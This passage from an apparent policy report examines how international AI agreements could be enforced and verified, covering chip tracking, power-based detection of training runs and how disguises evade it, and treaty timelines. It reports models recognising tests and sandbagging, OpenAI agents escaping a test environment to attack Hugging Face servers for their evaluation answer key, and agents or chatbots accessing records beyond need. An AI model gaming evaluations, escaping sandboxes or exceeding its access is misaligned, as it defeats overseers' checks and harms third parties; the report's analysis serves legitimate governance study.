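The members in that example can do without the failing country, but a member that shut out American AI would immediately hurt its own hospitals and banks. The FATF's record suggests that auditors would criticise the United States but that it would face no consequences.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but would also give each a say over its own certificate. They also warn that in the stronger version, if a few large markets left, others might follow until little enforcement remained.

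China would be hard to exclude for a different reason. A software firm anywhere can build a published Chinese model into a product without leaving an obvious trace. Trager and colleagues concede that controlling software is harder than controlling goods. An import ban would probably stop a large cloud service but not a free download.

Aviation provides one case in which other countries refused a leading power's product. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second of its type to crash in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe and many others followed. The United States, whose regulator had approved the plane, did not ground it until 13 March. Countries could ground the 737 MAX without shutting out American aviation as a whole, and most airlines had other planes to fly. Similarly, refusing a single AI model that had failed a test would be easier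 than refusing all of a country's AI, provided that a competitor's model could do the job.

Some AI would fall outside the scheme even if all the leading states joined. The proposal covers only civilian systems, so a government could avoid it by moving a project under military control. An import ban also wouldn't affect a model that a company keeps for its own research. Withholding chips could slow such a project, but not in a country that makes enough of its own.

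Governments could try a modest version without creating a new organization. The testing institutes could agree on a test for one dangerous ability, and ISO and IEC could make it a standard with Chinese and American votes. Any country could then refuse models that had not passed. The test would probably be out of date by the time the committee approved it. To avoid that, the standard could specify how to run and report a test, and let the institutes update the questions.

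## Could anyone check that an AI agreement is being kept?

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. The same problem arises for AI because inspectors would need to enter data centres, which hold developers' most valuable secrets and sometimes a government's. In late 2026 inspectors could have checked compliance with some duties to test models and report incidents, but not with a strict limit on training.

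### Too little inspection, or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to be sure it doesn't. For a deal to work, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal.

Suppose a 70% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If inspectors can achieve an 80% chance of catching it before they learn too much, the two states can agree on a level of inspection that gives a chance between 70% and 80%. If inspectors can achieve only 50%, any inspections strict enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, and the states go on arming although a deal would leave both better off. The states avoid this problem if spying alone gives them enough assurance.

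The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily count them. They never agreed on limits for aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Data centres resemble those factories because the same chips can quickly switch from serving customers to training a new model.

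The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can partly reconcile inspection with secrecy. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The final treaty had narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

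Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They rely heavily on what officials wrote at the time, but officials may cite secrecy to avoid a deal they dislike for other reasons. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Spies also did less well between the world wars than the theory suggests, since the United States missed most of Japan's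 violations of the naval treaty. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we need to know why adversaries would negotiate at all before anyone works on verification.

### Germs, gas and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

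From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger its biodefence work and its companies' secrets and still fail to catch cheats. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so inspections would have needed to be very intrusive to find much.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors watch them destroy the weapons. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, where the host can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty. Companies accepted these procedures partly because the industry helped to develop them.

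The Chemical Weapons Convention's failures concerned weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Five months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain blamed Moscow. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none has.

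The IAEA checks the nuclear material that a state declares. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile working on uranium enrichment at the same site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

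In 1997 the IAEA's member states approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. States that accept it must report on their mines, their research and their production of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The protocol is in force in about 140 states.

Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response. In 1992, the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

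### What could inspectors look for?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors must check both that declared computing power is used as its owners say and that nobody is using undeclared computing power. Before 1991, the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites Iraq declared but had no good way to find undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three use equipment: security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. These three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined government could probably get around the equipment until researchers solve several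 hard problems.

| What to check | What outsiders can observe | What a check could expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups of chips | Buildings, cooling, electricity use, chip sales | Where a government keeps its military data centres | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Training runs | Power use, data traffic, the developer's records | Model designs, training data, users' text | Laboratory experiments and first pilots |
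| Tests before release | How the model performs | The model itself, and details of how to make weapons | In use, though a pass proves little |
| Incident reports | Harm to people outside the company | Security flaws and embarrassing mistakes | Some legal duties, but few records of near misses |

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. MIRI's draft treaty would place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision, but satellites can reliably find only data centres more than 600 times that size.

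Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence services could presumably do better. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

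A violator might spread a hidden training run over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers how inspectors in the United States could look for these sites by combining electricity data with random visits. They would need to find only one to know that something was wrong. About 300 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one if 1% of the suspected buildings were involved, or about 3,000 visits if 0.1% were.

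New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes nearly all of them and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check roughly where it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method in which a server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Governments would probably resist these checks on chips that serve their armed forces.

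### Recognising a training run

Chips that train a large model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that chips serving customers don't show. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised the training in four ways, their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule.

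Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that compares the current supplied to AI chips with a recording of permitted work. It treats anything that doesn't match as suspicious, so inspectors would not have to foresee every trick. The monitor caught all 188 training episodes hidden among other work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. The method can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recording.

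A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install and guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them. With the best disguise they found, the meter missed most five-minute samples but still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, that disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing power to get the same result. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre, but the field is moving quickly. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

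Power use can show that someone is training a model, but not which model or for what purpose. A treaty that allowed some training would therefore need records. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and register a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would choose a stretch of the training run, repeat it and see whether they got the same result. They would need the developer's code and data to do this, so they would work in a neutral data centre that both sides had secured.

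Engineers have started to build tools for checking such an agreement. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats work done on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. The old problem of protecting secrets remains. Gargiulo and Kulp note that similar measurements have let attackers recover a model's design and even users' text.

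Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that states probably could after about five years of serious effort. Meters built into the chips could take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years before enough data centres have them.

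Governments in a hurry could use human inspectors instead of waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. They are probably right, but Coe and Vaynman would expect governments to refuse that access. A complete shutdown is easier to check than a limit, since a data centre without power can't train anything. A shutdown is the strictest rule and would need the least new technology to verify, but governments are also least likely to accept it.

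### Tests that a model can recognise

Government institutes in several countries already test frontier models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers, and the European Commission can demand access. To test a model properly, evaluators need versions without its usual safeguards, and developers guard those versions closely. Governments also keep some test questions secret, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains information about making one.

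A developer could submit one version of a model for inspection and use another. Inspectors can detect this by comparing digital fingerprints, if they have access to the systems where the model runs. A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is harder to deal with. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. That September, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

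A model that recognises a test might act more cautiously than it would in use, or perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. IAEA inspectors have no comparable problem when they weigh uranium, because weighing doesn't change it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of testing.

A test can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Governments can reasonably use tests to decide when extra duties begin, but they should be much more careful about treating a pass as proof that a model is safe, and they should keep monitoring the model after release.

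### Accidents that nobody reports

Outsiders can see an incident if it harms them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but they can't see what happened inside the AI developer beforehand. The AI auditor August writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that OpenAI's own teams had seen warning signs for weeks. In a smaller case, August found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record, because no rule required one.

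The European rules for high-risk systems would not have covered this case even if they had already applied, because they don't count near misses that harm nobody as serious incidents. Companies also have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can reveal a weakness to attackers or lead to a lawsuit. If a country reports no incidents, its AI may be very safe, or it may keep poor records. Inspectors could find out which by comparing reports with developers' logs and by protecting staff who disclose problems.

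The United States and China could start with less. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments consult after an incident and review what happened. Even that would need an agreed definition of an incident, which the September texts don't contain.

### When less computing power is enough

The IAEA's inspectors look for the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. Unlike that amount, the computing power needed for a given AI ability shrinks every year. At the rate cited by Ho and colleagues, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today, about the fewest that satellites can reliably find, would need only 100 in four years.

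Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violators need fewer chips, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to break down. Monitoring known chips should hold up better, because inspectors check each one regardless of how many a violator needs, but it becomes more expensive as more people become able to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary gaming chips, and inspectors could hardly supervise all of those.

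Harack and colleagues assumed rapid progress of this kind and still thought data-centre rules could become verifiable. Their plan would extend inspections to small data centres. Inspectors could also monitor the newest and most capable systems for longer, since these will probably still need large data centres. OpenAI's perplexity proposal avoids the problem by measuring the model itself, but inspectors would need access to every model that might be over the limit.

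### Who would do the checking?

A deal between the United States and China could rely partly on intelligence services, because each government can act on evidence it would never show to anyone else. Satellites and spies may be enough to check a rule about very large data centres, as intelligence gathering was for limits on battleships, but the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests they would be a poor way to check a rule about small training runs. Nobody can yet check the two governments' informal understanding on military AI, because neither has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

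The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government has often been slow to act on violations it knew about because it wanted to protect the negotiations. An AI deal could reduce this temptation by specifying the response in advance, for example by giving each side the right to resume training if the other refused an inspection.

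The two countries would also have to trust the equipment. Neither is likely to accept a sensor that the other designed in secret. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from several countries including the United States and China, discusses how the two could develop methods that both trust. Work on these methods could start before the governments agree on any limit.

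A treaty with many members needs an inspectorate, because most countries have no satellites or spies that could check compliance, and few would take the word of the United States or China. Coe and Vaynman see a neutral inspector as one way to avoid the problem they describe, if it reports only whether a state is complying. But the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows how easily a government can destroy trust in inspectors. Mixed teams and equipment that both rivals have examined would help. China would still have reason to worry about inspectors in its data centres while the United States restricts its access to chips.

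A coalition or a regional regulator can inspect data centres on its own territory, but it can't enter a laboratory abroad without permission. Existing bodies could check national regulators instead of companies, as aviation auditors do, but those regulators would still need access to data centres.

Checking company rules requires outside auditors with access to systems in development as well as finished products. August wants audits to cover test environments, where OpenAI's agents began their break-in. A government would need the right to read the audits under the White House accord before it could rely on them.

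## How long do agreements take, and can one route prepare another?

Governments may need about five years to develop ways to verify a limit on AI training, and they would also have to negotiate the limit. Eleven earlier agreements took between four months and more than twenty years to go from first proposal to finished text.

Times in the table are measured from the month when a government or a body of governments first formally proposed the agreement. Scientists' warnings and campaigners' appeals don't count. For the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the starting point is the decision to negotiate them, because governments had already taken up the subject in the parent treaties.

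| Agreement | First formal proposal | Text agreed | In force | Proposal to text | Text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 (G7 leaders) | September 1986 | October 1986 | 4 months | 1 month |
| US–Soviet hotline | December 1962 (United States) | June 1963 | June 1963 | 6 months | None |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 (Canada) | September 1997 | March 1999 | 11 months | 1 year 6 months |
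| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 (Vienna conference) | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 (climate conference) | December 1997 | February 2005 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months |
| IAEA statute | December 1953 (United States) | October 1956 | July 1957 | 2 years 10 months | 9 months |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | September 2019 (Council of Europe) | May 2024 | Not yet | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months so far |
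| UN cybercrime convention | October 2017 (Russia) | December 2024 | Not yet | 7 years 2 months | 2 years so far |
| Partial nuclear test ban | April 1954 (India) | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 years 4 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 (Ireland) | June 1968 | March 1970 | 9 years 8 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 (Soviet Union and allies) | September 1992 | April 1997 | 20 years 6 months | 4 years 7 months |

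The median time to a text is 2 years and 10 months, but the figures depend heavily on the start date chosen. The Montreal Protocol took two and a half years by the table's count, but more than six if counted from May 1981, when the UN Environment Programme decided to work on an ozone treaty. The cybercrime treaty took seven years, or five if counted from the General Assembly's vote in December 2019. The table also leaves out talks that never produced a treaty, such as those on autonomous weapons, so it makes negotiation look faster than it is.

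More participants usually mean longer talks. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* gives an example from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of parties was not the only reason it took longer. Disputes over inspections can cause even longer delays. The Soviet Union refused for years to let foreign inspectors look for chemical weapons on its territory. After it agreed in 1987, governments needed another five years to finish the treaty banning them.

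### How do these times compare with AI forecasts?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

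That leaves about 13 months from early December 2026. Three of the eleven agreements had a text within 13 months of the first proposal, but only the hotline and the convention on nuclear accidents were in force by then. Within three years, six had a text and three were in force. If we date the proposal for a UN treaty on AI from President Erdoğan's request in September 2026, a treaty negotiated at the median pace would have a text in July 2029.

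The forecast is the less reliable half of this comparison. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates then hardly changed in August. Less than three months later they jumped forward, mainly because of a single report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

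The group has also overestimated how fast AI would advance before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the measurable predictions in an earlier scenario and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had expected, a figure they later raised to 75%. Other forecasters moved their dates forward in November too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that there are many sceptics.

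Even if the forecast is off by a few years, the slower kinds of treaty would still take too long, though the difference would matter a lot for the faster ones. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down, which an agreement might do. Lifland and colleagues would like an industry-wide pause first, to give diplomats time to negotiate an international agreement. Past treaties took as long as they did partly because governments were in no hurry.

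### Do accidents speed agreement?

Governments acted quickly after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the accident until 28 April, after detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout. On 5 May the G7 leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Experts drafted it in about four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, together with a convention on emergency assistance.

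Under the convention, a state must now warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a nuclear accident could affect, and say when and where the accident happened. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it did so in a month.

The drafters could start from guidelines on what governments should report, which IAEA experts had written after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the agency had published in early 1985. Governments had wanted the guidelines to be voluntary, but after Chernobyl they were willing to accept binding rules. Agreement was also easier because giving a warning takes almost no money or effort. Rules on how to run reactors safely were harder to agree on, and governments didn't finish a convention on them until 1994.

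The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. In January 1914, 13 countries signed a convention in London that required lifeboat places for everyone on board, constant radio watch and a shared ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War broke out before the convention took effect, and a replacement convention entered into force only in 1933. Ships became safer anyway, because Britain and the United States had already tightened their own lifeboat rules and American ships were patrolling for ice by 1913.

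The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 produced much less, although governments had the same agency and a safety convention they could amend. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to design new reactors to prevent large releases of radiation and to upgrade old ones towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed it. In February 2015, nearly four years after the disaster, the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Upgrading old reactors is expensive, and no government had to pay for anything similar in 1986.

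The Bhopal gas leak killed far more people than the Chernobyl explosion did at the time, but the gas stayed in one city. The worldwide treaty on major industrial accidents that followed in 1993 has only about 20 parties. So an accident seems to speed agreement mainly when the harm crosses borders and governments can respond with an undemanding duty, preferably one already drafted.

### What did the Hugging Face break-in set off?

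On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported attacks on its servers from an unknown source. *The OpenAI* (Masaracchia) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Uppsala University (2026) writes that the models were trying to get the answer key to their own evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

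The UN's scientific panel responded most directly, with its September account of the break-in. The break-in is also fairly clearly linked to the Security Council meeting of 23 September, where Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, was among those due to speak, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the Council heard warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation).

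But the Council had already met on AI in 2023 and 2024, and Security Council Report noted that South Korea was planning another high-level briefing for September 2025. A meeting in 2026 was likely even without the break-in. The break-in probably changed the meeting's subject from AI and security in general to losing control of AI.

After discussing AI's potential and risks, the Norwegian and Finnish call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, mentions recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards", a description that fits the break-in well.

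The influence on the US–China incident channel is plausible but harder to show. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The clauses the two governments published don't mention the break-in.

The Paris Call of November is even harder to trace to the break-in. It opens by stating a shared interest in building AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge to share warnings about serious incidents, but the text on that point only recognises that sharing information is valuable.

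People outside government have used the break-in to argue for different remedies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites it as proof that AI needs stricter guardrails, while Uppsala University cites it to argue for a multinational AI partnership. An accident can strengthen several proposals without helping governments choose between them.

In early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, no new treaty required governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Experts had finished drafting both conventions within the same time after Chernobyl. The break-in killed nobody, and OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so other governments had less reason to demand a treaty. They also had no body like the IAEA to convene them, and no agreed definition of an AI incident to put in a draft.

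### Is it better to start small?

If governments can't get everyone to agree in time, they could start with the most willing states. In 1998, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that this also produces deeper agreements, as long as the founders admit other states only as those states become more willing to cooperate. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Gilligan explains their reasoning and then disputes it.

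Imagine eleven countries that pollute the same sea. The cleanest wants to discharge 10 tonnes a year, the next 20, and so on up to 110. Members of an agreement vote on one ceiling that applies to each of them. If all eleven join, the country in the middle decides, and the ceiling is 60 tonnes. If only the five cleanest join, the ceiling is 30.

The small agreement sets a stricter limit but reduces pollution less. Total pollution without any agreement is 660 tonnes. A ceiling of 30 tonnes each for the five cleanest countries lowers the total to 630, because only two of them have to cut anything. A ceiling of 60 tonnes each for all countries would lower it to 510, assuming the cleaner ones don't pollute more because the ceiling allows it. The dirtiest countries might refuse to sign, however. An AI coalition without the United States or China resembles the small agreement, since it would leave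 out the countries with the most to cut.

Gilligan objects that agreements needn't set the same limit for everyone. If each country can bargain over its own limit, a reluctant member doesn't weaken the limits on the others, and the conflict between breadth and depth disappears. The Montreal Protocol, for example, permitted different amounts for different countries. It entered into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption.

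This is promising for some AI rules. Countries could, for example, have different deadlines for licensing developers or different amounts of monitoring. It helps less with a capability threshold, because a model that one country considers too dangerous doesn't become safe in another. Giving the two leading countries different limits from everyone else would also raise the same complaint as the divide between nuclear haves and have-nots.

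A conflict between breadth and depth can also appear later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, points out that an organisation may become less effective as it admits members, even if it had no such problem at first. The danger is greatest under a consensus rule, which gives every new member a veto. A coalition on AI that plans to grow should therefore adopt majority voting first.

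### One central body or many?

In autumn 2026 governments were working on AI governance in coalitions, between Washington and Beijing, and at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation thinks these efforts might eventually come together at the UN. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considered whether a single organisation would do better than separate efforts.

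A central body has more power than several separate ones. The WTO is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to poor countries and campaign groups that can't send experts to every meeting. And it can prevent the contradictions that arise between separate agreements. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with HFCs, which made climate change worse.

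But a central body takes a long time to set up and may adapt badly afterwards. It also gives companies a single organisation to lobby. If the body fails, it can discredit later attempts, and if it does nothing, it can hinder better ones. Cihon and colleagues therefore warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than having many bodies. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended watching whether the various bodies contradict or support one another.

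Separate efforts sometimes combine. The GATT and many smaller trade agreements merged into the WTO, but that took decades. Meanwhile, governments move issues to whichever forum suits them, and powerful governments do this best. When developing countries raised intellectual property in a UN trade body, rich countries moved the subject to a specialised UN agency and later to the WTO, where they got stronger protection.

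The United States has similar opportunities with AI. It rejects governance through the UN but works with allies in the network of testing institutes. Britain hopes to agree on common standards in the G20 in 2027, but Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. China can also choose between the UN and its own organisation, WAICO. Moving a subject to another forum may still be useful if it breaks a deadlock, as it did for landmines, but it does harm when governments use one forum as an excuse to do nothing in another.

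### From an incident channel to a treaty

The US–China incident channel could grow into a treaty like the one on nuclear accidents, in four steps:

1. The two governments define an incident. At the Security Council, Altman asked for a system that classifies incidents as well as reporting them (Xinhua). Nuclear regulators have had a seven-level scale since 1990. A similar one for AI could require a warning from, say, level three upwards.
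2. Each government requires its developers to report to it within a set time, since it can't pass on what it doesn't know.
3. Officials practise with invented incidents, and then use the channel for a real one.
4. They open the arrangement to other countries, and a neutral office passes each warning to the governments it concerns, as the IAEA does.

The first three steps might take a year or two if both governments wanted them. The fourth is the most likely to fail. Writing about the talks with China, Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments would also hesitate to tell more than 190 others about a flaw that attackers could use. One solution is to send every member a short warning and give the technical details only to those who need them to protect themselves.

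An incident that hurt people in several countries could make the fourth step possible, because their governments would demand to know what had happened. The treaty would be shallow, but states could add to it later, for instance by requiring a developer to suspend work on a system after an incident at level six.

### From company tests to law

Another sequence starts with the tests that companies already run. The German Marshall Fund reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others are developing voluntary standards for the security of frontier AI. The government testing institutes could turn the best of the companies' tests into a common method. ISO and IEC could make that method an international standard, and legislatures could then require developers to meet it. If several countries' laws referred to the same standard, their regulators could accept each other's test results without a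 treaty.

If ISO and IEC started work on a standard in January 2027 and took the usual three years, they would finish in early 2030. California took about a year to bring its frontier AI law from a bill into force, while the EU took more than four years from a proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models. A law that waited for the standard would therefore apply sometime between early 2031 and mid-2034. Legislatures could save most of that time by writing the law while the committees were still working and leaving the technical details to the standard.

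This sequence will probably stall when legislators have to choose a pass mark. A standard can describe how to run a test without setting a limit beyond which a result is too dangerous, but a law that restrains anyone has to set one. A limit that one company meets easily may stop its rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have published comparable measurements, but neither has proposed a number at which to stop.

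The European Commission could act without Congress, since it can already restrict the sale of models it considers too risky. In the United States, it may take a serious accident to get a pass mark into law. An accident would help much more if the standard were already written, as the IAEA's guidelines were in 1986.
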